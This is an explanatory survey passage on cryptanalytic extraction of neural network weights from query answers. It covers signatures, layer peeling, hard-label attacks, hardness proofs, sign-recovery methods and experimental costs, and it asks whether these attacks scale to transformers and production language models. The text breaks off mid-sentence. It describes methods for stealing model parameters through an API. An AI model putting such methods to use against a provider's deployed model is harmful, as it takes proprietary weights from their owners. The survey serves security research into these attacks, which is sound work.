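# Can cryptanalytic extraction of neural network weights scale to deep production models and transformers?

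## What parameter extraction is and what it needs from its target

Parameter extraction is the recovery of a neural network's weights and biases from its answers to chosen inputs. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, and training is the expensive process that sets those numbers. Companies that sell access to a network usually keep the numbers on their own servers and let customers send inputs and receive outputs. The attacker has only what a customer has. They choose an input, send it, record the output, and repeat for as long as they can afford to. One such exchange is a query, and the network under attack is the target. (Some attackers also measure a chip's power use or its timing. That is a different subject.)

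Baum posed the problem in 1991, but its present form comes from cryptography. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that it is really a code-breaking problem. A block cipher, the standard tool for encrypting data, alternates public nonlinear steps with linear steps that depend on a secret key, and a neural network has the same structure with secret weights in place of the key. Cryptanalysts have long studied attackers who choose the plaintext, look at the ciphertext and work back to the key. Designers build ciphers, but not neural networks, to withstand such attacks. However, networks compute with rounded real numbers, and rounding hinders the attacker in a way that has no close parallel in ciphers.

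### Recovering weights versus training an imitation

An easier way to copy a model is to train another one on its outputs. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues did this to an image classifier with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Using 4,000 queries and a stock of unlabelled images, they trained a copy that reached 93.29%, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a working classifier.

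The copy is still a different network, with its own mistakes. In another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the imitator the target's exact training setup and measured how often the two networks chose the same label. The networks agreed on about 93% of test images, but on only about 60% of inputs made of random pixels. Using the same random choices in both training runs barely raised agreement on the test images, because tiny differences in how graphics processors add numbers were enough to produce a different network.

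Parameter extraction aims to solve for a network's weights. It succeeds if the recovered network is functionally equivalent to the target, meaning that it gives the same output on every permitted input, even if the stored weights differ. Because computers round numbers, Carlini and colleagues in 2020 used a definition with tolerances. Two networks are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the set. A stricter goal, exact extraction, would reproduce every stored number. No attacker can do this through queries alone, because networks with different weights can give identical outputs.

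### A network with two neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum s through a fixed function, the activation. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, s). When the sum is negative the neuron is off and outputs nothing; when it is positive the neuron is on and passes the sum along. Here is a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

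f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 2) + 2·max(0, −x + 4) + 1

The attacker knows that the network has this shape but none of the numbers in it. Suppose they send six queries.

| x | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 11 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 25 | 31 |

Two neurons can bend the graph at most twice, so it has at most three straight pieces. No three neighbouring points in the table lie on one line, so each piece must contain exactly two of them. The pieces are therefore 9 − 2x, then 4x + 3, then 6x − 5. The first two lines meet at x = 1 and the last two at x = 4. These are the critical points, the inputs at which a ReLU neuron switches between off and on and changes the output's slope.

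A neuron with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v switches where wx + b = 0, and it changes the slope there by v·|w|. At x = 1 the slope goes from −2 to 4, a change of 6, so b = −w and v·|w| = 6. The true values (w = 2, b = −2, v = 3) satisfy this, but so do w = 1, b = −1, v = 6 and w = 60, b = −60, v = 0.1. All of these compute the same function at every x, so no number of queries can tell them apart. Queries also can't reveal the order of the neurons, because swapping the two terms of a sum doesn't change the result.

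The attacker still needs each neuron's sign, which is the side of its critical surface on which it is active. For example, the terms 6·max(0, x − 1) and 6·max(0, 1 − x) both increase the graph's slope by 6 at x = 1, but the first neuron is active to the right of the kink and the second to the left. The two functions differ by the straight line 6x − 6, so the kink alone does not determine which is correct.

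Here the far left of the graph settles it. A neuron that is off there adds nothing to the slope, and one that is on subtracts its own slope change. The four possible sign combinations would give slopes of 0, −2, −6 and −8. The attacker measured −2, so the neuron with its kink at 4 is on at the left and the other is off. One more equation, f(0) = 9, fixes the final constant:

6·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, 4 − x) + 1

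This agrees with the target everywhere, though it stores 1, −1 and 6 where the target stores 2, −2 and 3. Four combinations are easy to check, but the number doubles with every neuron. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so larger networks need a better method than trying every one.

### Signatures, and peeling off layers

Real networks have many inputs, so a first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface rather than at a point. The attacker finds a point on that surface by using binary search along a straight line through the input space to locate where the slope changes.

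Suppose the neuron that switches at this surface has weights 2, −6 and 4 on three inputs, and an outgoing weight of 3. The attacker measures the output's slope along each input just before and just after the surface, and subtracts. Every other neuron contributes equally on both sides, so the subtraction leaves 6, −18 and 12, or −6, 18 and −12, depending on the side where the neuron is active. The ratios are 1 : −3 : 2 in both cases.

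This is the neuron's signature, its incoming weights known up to one unknown multiplier. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the list of weights divided by the first one, here (1, −3, 2). The weighted sum plus the bias must be zero at the critical point, so the bias is also known up to the same multiplier. The multiplier's size does not matter, as in the small example, but its sign does.

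In a network with several layers, the kinks an attacker finds along a line come from all of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to sort them. The attacker collects many of these critical points and computes a candidate signature for each, as if it belonged to the first layer. Points from the same first-layer neuron give matching signatures, while points from deeper neurons mostly give signatures that match no others. If the layer has 20 neurons, the attacker keeps the 20 largest clusters of matching signatures and then determines each neuron's sign.

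Once the first layer is recovered, the attacker can compute its output for any input, so the second layer becomes the first layer of a shorter network and can be extracted the same way. Researchers call this peeling off a layer. The unknown multipliers don't prevent this. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the next layer absorbs them. If a recovered neuron's output is half its true size, the recovered weights that act on it are twice as large. The next layer absorbs a scrambled neuron order in the same way. The last layer has no activation, so the attacker can find its weights by solving linear equations.

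The attacker has less control with each layer. Suppose the two neurons above feed a second layer. Between x = 1 and x = 4 both are on, and as x grows the first rises exactly as fast as the recovered second one falls, so a second-layer neuron's kink there reveals only the difference between its two incoming weights. Beyond x = 4 the second neuron is off, and a kink reveals only the weight on the first. The attacker has to combine partial signatures from different regions, and in a deep network it is unclear whether the attacker can reach the regions needed. Errors in the recovered layers also affect the recovery of later ones, since every later computation passes through them.

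The method also makes demands on the target. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues list the customary ones:

- the network is fully connected (each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer) and uses ReLU;
- the attacker knows how many layers it has and how wide they are;
- it accepts any vector of real numbers as input;
- it returns its complete numerical output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

The second requirement is the least strict. Shen and colleagues removed it for ReLU networks by guessing each layer's width and checking whether the next step fails. For instance, if the guess is too large by three, the signatures computed for the following layer end in exactly three zeros.

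### What the attacker gets to see

The output side of the bargain varies a great deal. For a classifier, from most to least informative, an attacker might receive:

- the raw output, meaning a numerical score for every class;
- a probability for every class;
- probabilities for the few likeliest classes only;
- the likeliest class and its probability;
- a hard label, which names the winning class and nothing else.

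Probabilities contain almost as much information as raw scores. Softmax, the function that produces them, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by their sum. Adding the same number to every score, such as 5, leaves the probabilities unchanged, and apart from rounding, this common shift is the only information lost. Leaving some probabilities out of the list loses more information.

An attacker who sees only hard labels cannot find critical points by measuring changes in slope. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker moving from a picture that the network labels "dog" to one that it labels "car". The input crosses many critical points on the way, but the label stays "dog" through all of them. The attacker sees only the switch to "car", which happens where the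 two scores are equal and need not be a critical point. However, the boundary between the two classes is flat within each linear piece of the network and generally changes direction where it crosses a critical surface, so an attacker can find critical points by following the boundary and looking for bends.

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. An attacker who sees only the generated text has something like a series of hard labels with sampling noise.

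Commercial services fall towards the less informative end of this range. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that no known production service returned the full list of logits, though some returned log probabilities for the top few tokens. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists 20 token probabilities for GPT-4 and Gemini, five for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and none for GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

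Inputs are also restricted. The attacks above change an input by a millionth and measure the response. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, a customer sends messages made of text, images, audio or files. Text is made of tokens from a fixed list, so it can't be changed by such small amounts. An image allows finer steps, but a standard pixel has only 256 levels per colour.

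### Inside a transformer block

Large language models are transformers, built from a stack of repeated units called blocks. This description of a block follows *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) and tracks only the last token of a sequence, because its output predicts the next token. The block receives one vector of d numbers for each token.

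Normalization comes first, usually as RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square size (with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Before the gain, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both come out as roughly (0.85, 1.13), so an attacker can't push a neuron over its threshold just by scaling up the input. Zheng and colleagues note that a neuron whose switching surface lies outside the reachable range stays on or off for every permitted input, and queries can't separate it from the rest.

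Attention then mixes information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a score for every token in the sequence, applies softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the token vectors. Write u for the normalized vector of the last token and uᵢ for that of token i. The weights αᵢ and the head's output are

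αᵢ = exp(u S uᵢᵀ) / Σₖ exp(u S uₖᵀ),  output = (Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ) C

With two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The attacker wants the matrices S and C. Inside the model, each is a product of smaller matrices and gains, and no query can reveal those factors, for the same reason that no query could reveal that the 6 above was 3 times 2. S, C and their counterparts in the rest of the block are the combinations that affect the output, which Zheng and colleagues call the effective parameters.

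A residual connection adds the sum of all the heads' outputs to the vector that originally came in. The result, z, goes through a second normalization and into the feed-forward network, which is an ordinary small network with one hidden layer. A second residual connection adds the outcome to z:

block output = z + G(N(z)),  where z = x + attention

Here x is the last token's incoming vector, N is the normalization, and G is the feed-forward network with the learned gain folded into it. The attacker sees only the final sum. The feed-forward network's input depends on the unknown attention weights, so the attacker cannot isolate either the attention or the feed-forward network.

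The hidden layer of G could use ReLU, but many language models use smoother functions. GELU multiplies s by the probability that a standard normal random number falls below s. SwiGLU computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit, applies the SiLU function, s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other.

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0. The slope of SiLU changes continuously, from about −0.09 at s = −2 to 0.5 at s = 0 and about 1.09 at s = 2, so a search for a sudden change of slope finds none. Softmax and RMSNorm are also smooth, so even a block with a ReLU feed-forward network is curved between its kinks, unlike the simple network, which is straight there.

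Weights can also be extracted from networks with smooth activations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) recovers weights behind GELU, SiLU and similar functions by using higher derivatives and the nearly straight stretches on either side of each function's bend. Early authors had thought smooth activations were a hard limit. Carlini and colleagues in 2020 called ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues excluded smooth activations from theirs because they have no critical points. The limit was in the technique, since a smooth function still depends on its weights.

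A deployed language model differs from the two-neuron network in every respect discussed so far. It has many more layers, each far wider, and usually computes in 16 bits or fewer rather than 64. Most of its components are smooth functions, and it takes tokens as input and returns text. The question is which of these differences might stop extraction outright and which might only increase the number of queries and hours it takes.

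## What has been proved about the cost of extraction as networks get deeper

Researchers have proved that shallow ReLU networks can be extracted with polynomial queries and running time, meaning that both grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube. With exponential growth, the work multiplies with every added neuron or layer, like the 2²⁵⁶ sign combinations in a layer of 256 neurons. For deep networks, the main theorem indicates that extraction can take more than polynomial work, but it concerns networks built to resist learning, and how extraction scales on ordinary trained networks is in dispute.

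### One and two hidden layers

With one hidden layer, the attacker can find the kinks along a line and measure the slope changes, much as with the two-neuron network. The trouble is that an arbitrary network can have kinks that are nearly impossible to find. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give this example:

F(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ) − max(0, 2x − 2a − δ)

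The function is zero everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + δ. Binary search fails because the slope is zero at both ends of the search range and, unless the midpoint happens to land on the bump, there too, so the attacker can't tell which half contains the bump. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/δ queries, and δ can be arbitrarily small. Therefore, no method can recover every weight of every one-hidden-layer network within a fixed number of queries.

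However, a bump that narrow has little effect on the output. Chen and colleagues proved that an attacker can always find an approximation of the network efficiently. Their algorithm produces a network whose mean squared difference from the target is at most ε on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The work required is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε. The algorithm divides a line into short equal intervals, compares the slopes at their midpoints to get candidate neurons, and fits a combination of the candidates by linear regression. Most of the proof deals with neurons so similar that their kinks lie close together, and shows that a much smaller group can replace them.

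Exact recovery requires excluding the awkward cases. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, assume that the network is in "general position". This means, among other things, that no two straight pieces of the graph along a search line lie on the same line, which rules out the flat stretches on either side of the bump. The condition is mild, because in a network with d inputs, changing each weight by a random amount of at most 2⁻ᵈ almost certainly makes the network satisfy it well enough for the algorithm to run in polynomial time. Under this assumption, the number of queries for one hidden layer of d₁ neurons grows as d₁·d plus a term that is usually smaller. With 784 inputs and 128 neurons, d₁·d is about 100,000, the same as the number of first-layer weights.

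Daniely and Granot's algorithm also avoids searching for the signs. In the two-neuron example, a wrong sign changed the recovered function only by a straight line, 6x − 6. The algorithm leaves the signs undetermined and adds a single linear term to the recovered network to correct all such errors.

They extend the result to two hidden layers (three layers counting the output layer) under two further conditions. The first hidden layer can't be wider than the input, and any change in a first-layer neuron's output must affect the final output. The second condition holds for most choices of weights if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Many of the networks researchers have attacked have hidden layers of equal width, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

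### Deep networks that hide a key

No guarantee of this kind can cover all deep networks if standard cryptography is secure. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, using pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into a single bit. Even after seeing its values at inputs of their choice, someone without the key can't predict its value at a new input noticeably better than by guessing. Small, shallow circuits can compute these functions, so a ReLU network can too, by imitating the circuits layer by layer.

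This isn't yet a proof, because a circuit accepts only zeros and ones, while an attacker can also send the network values such as 0.5, and its behaviour on them may reveal the key. A 2025 talk at the conference Real World Crypto, *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, described how an attacker can break, in linear time, the natural implementations of block ciphers as ReLU networks.

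The construction of Chen and colleagues prevents this. If f is the pseudorandom function, their network computes

F(z) = max(0, f(bits of z) − penalty(z))

The network converts each coordinate of z to 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so it turns coordinates very close to zero into fractions. The penalty is large for exactly those inputs and forces the output to zero. The penalty doesn't depend on the key, so the attacker could compute the answer to any real-valued query from one ordinary query to f. An efficient method that approximated F with mean squared error at most 1/16 on normally distributed inputs would therefore also predict f, which is assumed to be impossible.

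The result rules out accurate imitations as well as weight recovery, since it makes no assumption about the form of the attacker's copy. It needs one of two standard assumptions:

- *Decisional Diffie–Hellman.* In certain groups, someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ cannot efficiently distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random element. On this assumption, some networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn.
- *Learning with Errors.* Nobody can efficiently find a secret vector from many linear equations with small random errors in them. This gives hardness at some constant depth, which the theorem does not specify.

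The theorem doesn't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

That leaves the question open for networks with two to five hidden layers, since an efficient method approximates every network with one. Settling it looks difficult, because Chen and colleagues link it to the decades-old open question of how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function. The attacker's freedom to choose inputs matters. The same paper shows that some networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples alone, assuming the security of a relative of Learning with Errors, but Daniely and Granot recover many networks of that depth exactly by choosing the queries.

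These results concern the worst case. The theorem shows that some deep networks resist extraction, but there is no obvious reason for a network trained to sort photographs to contain a pseudorandom function. Someone could put one in deliberately. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) considers how to give networks cryptographic abilities such as decrypting their own inputs. For ordinary trained networks, the theorem implies only that any claim of polynomial-time extraction regardless of depth must depend on a condition that some networks violate. The argument over hard labels is largely about whether trained networks meet such a condition.

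### The claim that labels are enough

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first extraction attack that uses only hard labels. By their analysis, the number of queries doubles with each additional neuron, and the computation grows even faster. They could attack networks with many weights only if the networks had few neurons, which is possible because a single neuron may have thousands of inputs.

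At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented the attack that follows the boundary between two classes and looks for bends. They describe its query count and running time as polynomial. At a bend, two flat pieces of the boundary meet, and the attacker measures the direction of each. Their intersection lies entirely within the critical surface of the neuron whose switching causes the bend.

With three inputs, the two pieces are planes that meet in a line. The critical surface is a plane containing that line, but it could be tilted at any angle around it. A second bend caused by the same neuron elsewhere gives a second line, and the two lines fix the plane, which gives the attacker the neuron's signature. The attacker tests pairs of bends to find out which ones the same neuron caused, because two lines from different neurons will almost never fit in one plane.

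To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at a bend and walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. Later neurons tend to switch sooner on the side where the target neuron is on, because it passes changes forward there. A single comparison of the two sides can give the wrong sign, so the attacker repeats it at many bends. (An earlier method had already made sign recovery possible in polynomial time when the attacker can see raw outputs.) The attacker then peels off the layer and moves to the next. The original attack left out the output layer, which has no ReLUs. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) supplies a method for that layer and states that the combined attack still runs in polynomial time.

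Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can fail, for example if a neuron does not affect the shape of the boundary, but they consider this unlikely in normally trained networks.

### Neurons that never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, which appeared at the CRYPTO conference in 2026, argue that failure becomes normal as networks get deeper. The attack needs at least two bends from each neuron, so it needs inputs on both sides of each neuron's critical surface. There may be none. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes

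p = max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ + 1)

where h₁ and h₂ are outputs of first-layer ReLUs. These are never negative, so the neuron is always on and has no critical point that any input can reach. Ito and colleagues call such neurons persistent, and neurons that are always off dead. They include neurons that switch so rarely that an attacker with a limited number of queries will probably never see it happen.

To see how common the problem is, they trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They fed in normally distributed random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was on. The lowest frequencies of being on and of being off among the neurons in each layer fell exponentially with depth. In a separate search for a million bends, the number they found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often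 it switched. If a neuron is off for only one input in a billion, an attacker who samples inputs this way can expect to need an enormous number of queries to find its bends.

An attacker can safely leave out a dead neuron because its output is always zero. A persistent neuron contributes to the next layer on every input, so leaving it out distorts every signature the attacker computes for that layer. Ito and colleagues derived a bound on this distortion, then measured the distortion by omitting one persistent neuron from the ninth layer and recovering the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, then stopped helping. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width. They expect the same difficulty when the attacker sees raw outputs, because a bend that no input can reach can't be observed there either.

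Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a ReLU that is always on does nothing. The neuron above simply computes h₁ + 2h₂ + 1. Suppose a third-layer neuron takes p with weight 3 and another second-layer neuron, q, with weight −4, and has a bias of −5. It switches where

3(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) − 4q − 5 = 0, or 3h₁ + 6h₂ − 4q − 2 = 0

The attacker can already compute h₁, h₂ and q. They collect bends caused by the third-layer neuron and use them to fit this equation, up to a common multiplier. The coefficients of h₁ and h₂ are in the ratio 1 : 2, which is the signature of the persistent neuron. Its bias is combined with the −5, but the attacker doesn't need to separate the two. They put the neuron into the copy without a ReLU, and the weights and bias of the next layer compensate for its unknown multiplier and bias.

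The attacker needs some bends where q is on and some where it is off. While q is on, it is itself a linear function of h₁ and h₂, so the attacker can't tell its contribution from p's. For the same reason, if a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights. The copy still works, because the mixtures carry the same information to the next layer. Ito and colleagues tested this on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer and recovered the correct mixtures almost exactly.

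### What remains contested

Both sides could be right about their own networks. Carlini and colleagues attacked a network with four hidden layers, while the exponential trend comes from networks of 20 layers. But Ito and colleagues tested cross-layer extraction on networks with persistent neurons in the fourth layer, so the problem doesn't require extreme depth.

The exponential trend has also only been measured, on one plain architecture with random inputs, and not proved. An attacker who chooses inputs more cleverly might reach a rarely switching neuron that random inputs miss. This can't work for a neuron like p, which no input can turn off. For such neurons, the disagreement depends partly on what counts as success. Recovering every weight is impossible regardless of the attacker's resources, but cross-layer extraction can produce a functionally equivalent copy. If a neuron does switch,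 but very rarely, the copy will be wrong on the inputs that switch it. Nobody has proved that the improved attack as a whole takes polynomial time on trained deep networks.

Ito and colleagues also call both their own attack and the original "entirely theoretical", because the analysis assumes that the attacker can locate bends without numerical error. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the 2025 attack's sign-recovery tests on trained networks used the target's internals to compute the boundary's direction and detect switches. Carlini and colleagues have since added a demonstration using only labels, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

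The same 2026 paper partly closes that gap. Its method for finding signs needs no walking and usually no extra queries. It measures the angle between the neuron's critical surface and the class boundary on each side of a bend. This angle varies more from bend to bend on the side where the neuron is on, because there the neuron's own weights help determine the boundary's direction. About 50 bends per neuron are usually enough, compared with 100 to 1,000 for the older method. Ito and colleagues combined this method with cross-layer extraction and recovered trained networks from labels alone, with over 98% agreement on random inputs. This shows that the full attack can work on trained networks, but these had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, so the result provides little evidence of how the attack's cost grows.

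### When polynomial is still too slow

Even if nobody disputes that an attack takes polynomial time, it may still be too slow to run in practice. In the 2025 hard-label attack, the attacker has to sort the bends by neuron, and the straightforward way is to compare every pair. For n bends and a layer with d inputs, this takes time proportional to n²d³. Ten times as many bends would take 100 times as long, and ten times as many inputs would take 1,000 times as long.

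Carlini and colleagues left this step out of their reported running time and estimated that the naive approach would take weeks for a million bends. That estimate looks optimistic. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) timed the comparisons for the first layer of a network of the same shape, with 3,072 inputs, at about 2.3 seconds each. With 100,000 bends, the step required 1.3 billion comparisons, or about 826,000 hours (94 years) of computation, which could be divided among machines.

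The researchers then found a much faster method, which computes a single vector from each bend. This vector points in nearly the same direction as the responsible neuron's weights, or in nearly the opposite direction. Bends from the same neuron therefore have nearly parallel vectors, which the attacker can check with one multiplication per coordinate. On average, the amount of computation grows with n instead of n². Both methods take polynomial time, so that classification alone does not show which one is practical. Recovering the first layer's signatures with the new method took 6.4 hours, although the researchers still used internal access to find the bends.

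## Extraction experiments on ReLU networks: how depth and width limit the attack

In experiments, depth has limited extraction far more than the number of weights has. In 2020 an attack recovered about 100,000 weights from a network with one hidden layer in under an hour. By 2026 an attack could recover nearly all the weights of a network with eight hidden layers, but only when each of those layers had eight neurons.

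Researchers write a network's shape as a list of layer sizes. A 784-128-1 network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. A 784-16×8-1 network has eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Many of the attacked networks were image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, or on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each. Except where noted, the attacker saw raw outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

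### Full extraction of shallow networks

The largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020 was a 784-128-1 network with 100,480 weights. They used about 3 million queries (2²¹·⁵), or about 30 per weight. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most 0.00000004. On a network of the same shape, the earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues used fewer than half as many queries, but its copy's output could be off by as much as 34.

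The deeper targets were much smaller. An 80-40-20-1 network with 4,020 weights took about 370,000 queries to extract, and a 40-20-10-10-1 network with 1,110 weights took about 230,000. The copies were again almost exact. The size of these networks was limited by the computation needed to find the signs, rather than by queries or precision.

In the first layer, signs are easy to find as long as the layer is no wider than the input. The attacker can use the known signatures to compute an input change that alters one neuron's sum without changing any other sum in the layer. If the output changes, the neuron is on. In a later layer, this works only if enough independent changes get through the earlier ReLUs, which usually requires each layer to be about half as wide as the one before. For networks with other shapes, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs, which is feasible for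 a layer of 20 neurons but not for one of 256.

It is unclear how realistic these targets were. Carlini and colleagues describe the 100,480-weight network as trained on MNIST, but Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that all the 2020 tests used networks trained on random data. The difference matters because networks trained on real images turned out to be harder to extract.

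### Finding signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a method called the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts at a critical point of the neuron and changes the input slightly, in a direction that moves this neuron's sum as much as possible and the others' less. The attacker then makes the opposite change and compares how far the output moved each time, because the neuron contributes to the output only on the side where it is on.

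Suppose the neuron contributes 10 on its active side, where the other neurons together contribute 3. The output moves by 13 on that side and by −3 on the other, so the active side is the one with the larger movement. If the others contribute −3, the movements are 7 and 3, and the test is still right. If they contribute −6, the movements are 4 and 6, and the test is wrong. The other neurons' contribution varies between critical points, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 of them and takes a majority vote.

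The best direction for the change is parallel to the neuron's own weights, and the attacker can find it without knowing the sign. But the attacker can make only changes that pass through the earlier ReLUs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured this loss of control in a 3072-256×8-10 network trained on CIFAR-10. On average, 127 independent directions remained after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, and 68 from the fourth through the eighth. Few more are lost in the later layers because each layer mixes the surviving directions across its neurons before its ReLUs set some of the outputs to zero.

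The researchers roughly estimate that, for random weights, the strength of the neuron's own contribution relative to the others' is proportional to the square root of the share of directions available. With 68 directions for 256 neurons, it is about half of what it would be with full control. The difficulty of sign recovery should therefore increase over the first few layers and then level off.

The researchers solved systems of linear equations to find the signs for the first two hidden layers and the last one, and got every sign right. For the five layers in between, they used the wiggle, which got three of 1,280 signs wrong. All three were in the seventh layer and had close votes, so an attacker would know which signs to doubt. The wiggle took about four minutes per neuron. The reported total of 32 minutes for the whole network is a projection for a 256-core computer that processes a whole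 layer at once. Processing the neurons in the five middle layers one at a time would take more than three days.

This network has 1,249,802 parameters, far more than any earlier target, but Canales-Martínez and colleagues did not extract it. They tested only whether the signs could be found, assuming that the attacker already had every neuron's signature. A real attacker would have to recover the signatures through queries.

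### Where the time goes in a complete attack

Foerster and colleagues combined the 2020 signature method and the wiggle in one program and timed both. For the second layer of a 60-30×2-1 network, they estimated that the old sign search would take 5.4 million seconds, or about two months. The wiggle took 6.5 seconds. Recovering the signatures took 42 seconds, so it was now the slower step. For a 100-50×2-1 network, recovering the signatures took 207 seconds and finding the signs took 20, which the researchers later cut to 2.

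Part of that saving came from holding fewer votes. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected more critical points to correct any wrong signs, but Foerster and colleagues found that the votes settled after about 10 points and that using more than 15 to 25 hardly helped. Some neurons have weights very similar to those of others in the same layer, so any change that affects one also affects the others. For these neurons, Foerster and colleagues suggest trying both signs and continuing to the next layer, where a wrong guess makes signature recovery fail. This search is again exponential, but no more than ten neurons were doubtful or wrong in their tests, which means at most 1,024 combinations.

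The attacker can't accept a few wrong signs. Foerster and colleagues tested the effect of sign errors on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. Reversing one sign in the second layer lowered test accuracy, scored against the original model, to 94.5%, and reversing 28 signs lowered it to 27%. A single wrong sign also prevents the attacker from recovering the next layer's signatures.

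The complete attack worked on shallow networks trained on real images. Foerster and colleagues extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 minutes for earlier methods. But training on images made extraction slower. When both hidden layers had 64 neurons, recovering the second layer's signatures took an average of 135 seconds for a network trained on random data. It took 496 and 4,650 seconds for two MNIST networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The researchers attribute the difference to neurons that rarely become active, whose critical points are hard to find. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had also found that critical points took longer to find in a trained network, at about 110 seconds per neuron compared with 10 in an artificial network of similar size.

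The attack failed on deeper networks. In an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, the third layer alone took 19 hours. In a 784-16×8-1 network, the attack had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth after 36 hours, even though each of these layers has only 272 parameters.

### Why signatures fail in deep layers

Liu and colleagues showed at Eurocrypt 2026 that more computing time would not have solved this, because the 2020 method makes two mistakes that are rare in shallow networks but common in deep ones.

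The first occurs when the attacker has fewer independent measurements than unknown weights. Suppose that the first layer has outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the second layer's neurons, all of them on, compute

a = h₁,  b = h₂ + h₃,  c = h₁ + h₂

A neuron in the third layer has weights 2, 4 and 3 on a, b and c. At one of its critical points h₃ is off, so near that point the neuron's sum, leaving out the bias, is

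2h₁ + 4h₂ + 3(h₁ + h₂) = 5h₁ + 7h₂

The attacker can vary only h₁ and h₂, and so learns two numbers, 5 and 7, which aren't enough to determine three weights. The weights 2, 4, 3 fit, but so do 5, 7, 0 and any others of the form 5 − t, 7 − t, t. The 2020 method picks one of these solutions and treats it as the signature.

To avoid this, every earlier layer must have at least as many active neurons as the layer whose outputs the attacker is using. If each earlier layer independently has a 60% chance of meeting this condition, four layers all meet it about 13% of the time, and eight layers less than 2%. In a 784-8×8-1 MNIST network, only about 6% of critical points in the fourth layer gave a unique solution.

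Liu and colleagues keep the whole set of possible solutions at each critical point and look for the one that two points share. Suppose the same neuron has another critical point, where h₂ is off and h₃ is on. Its sum there is

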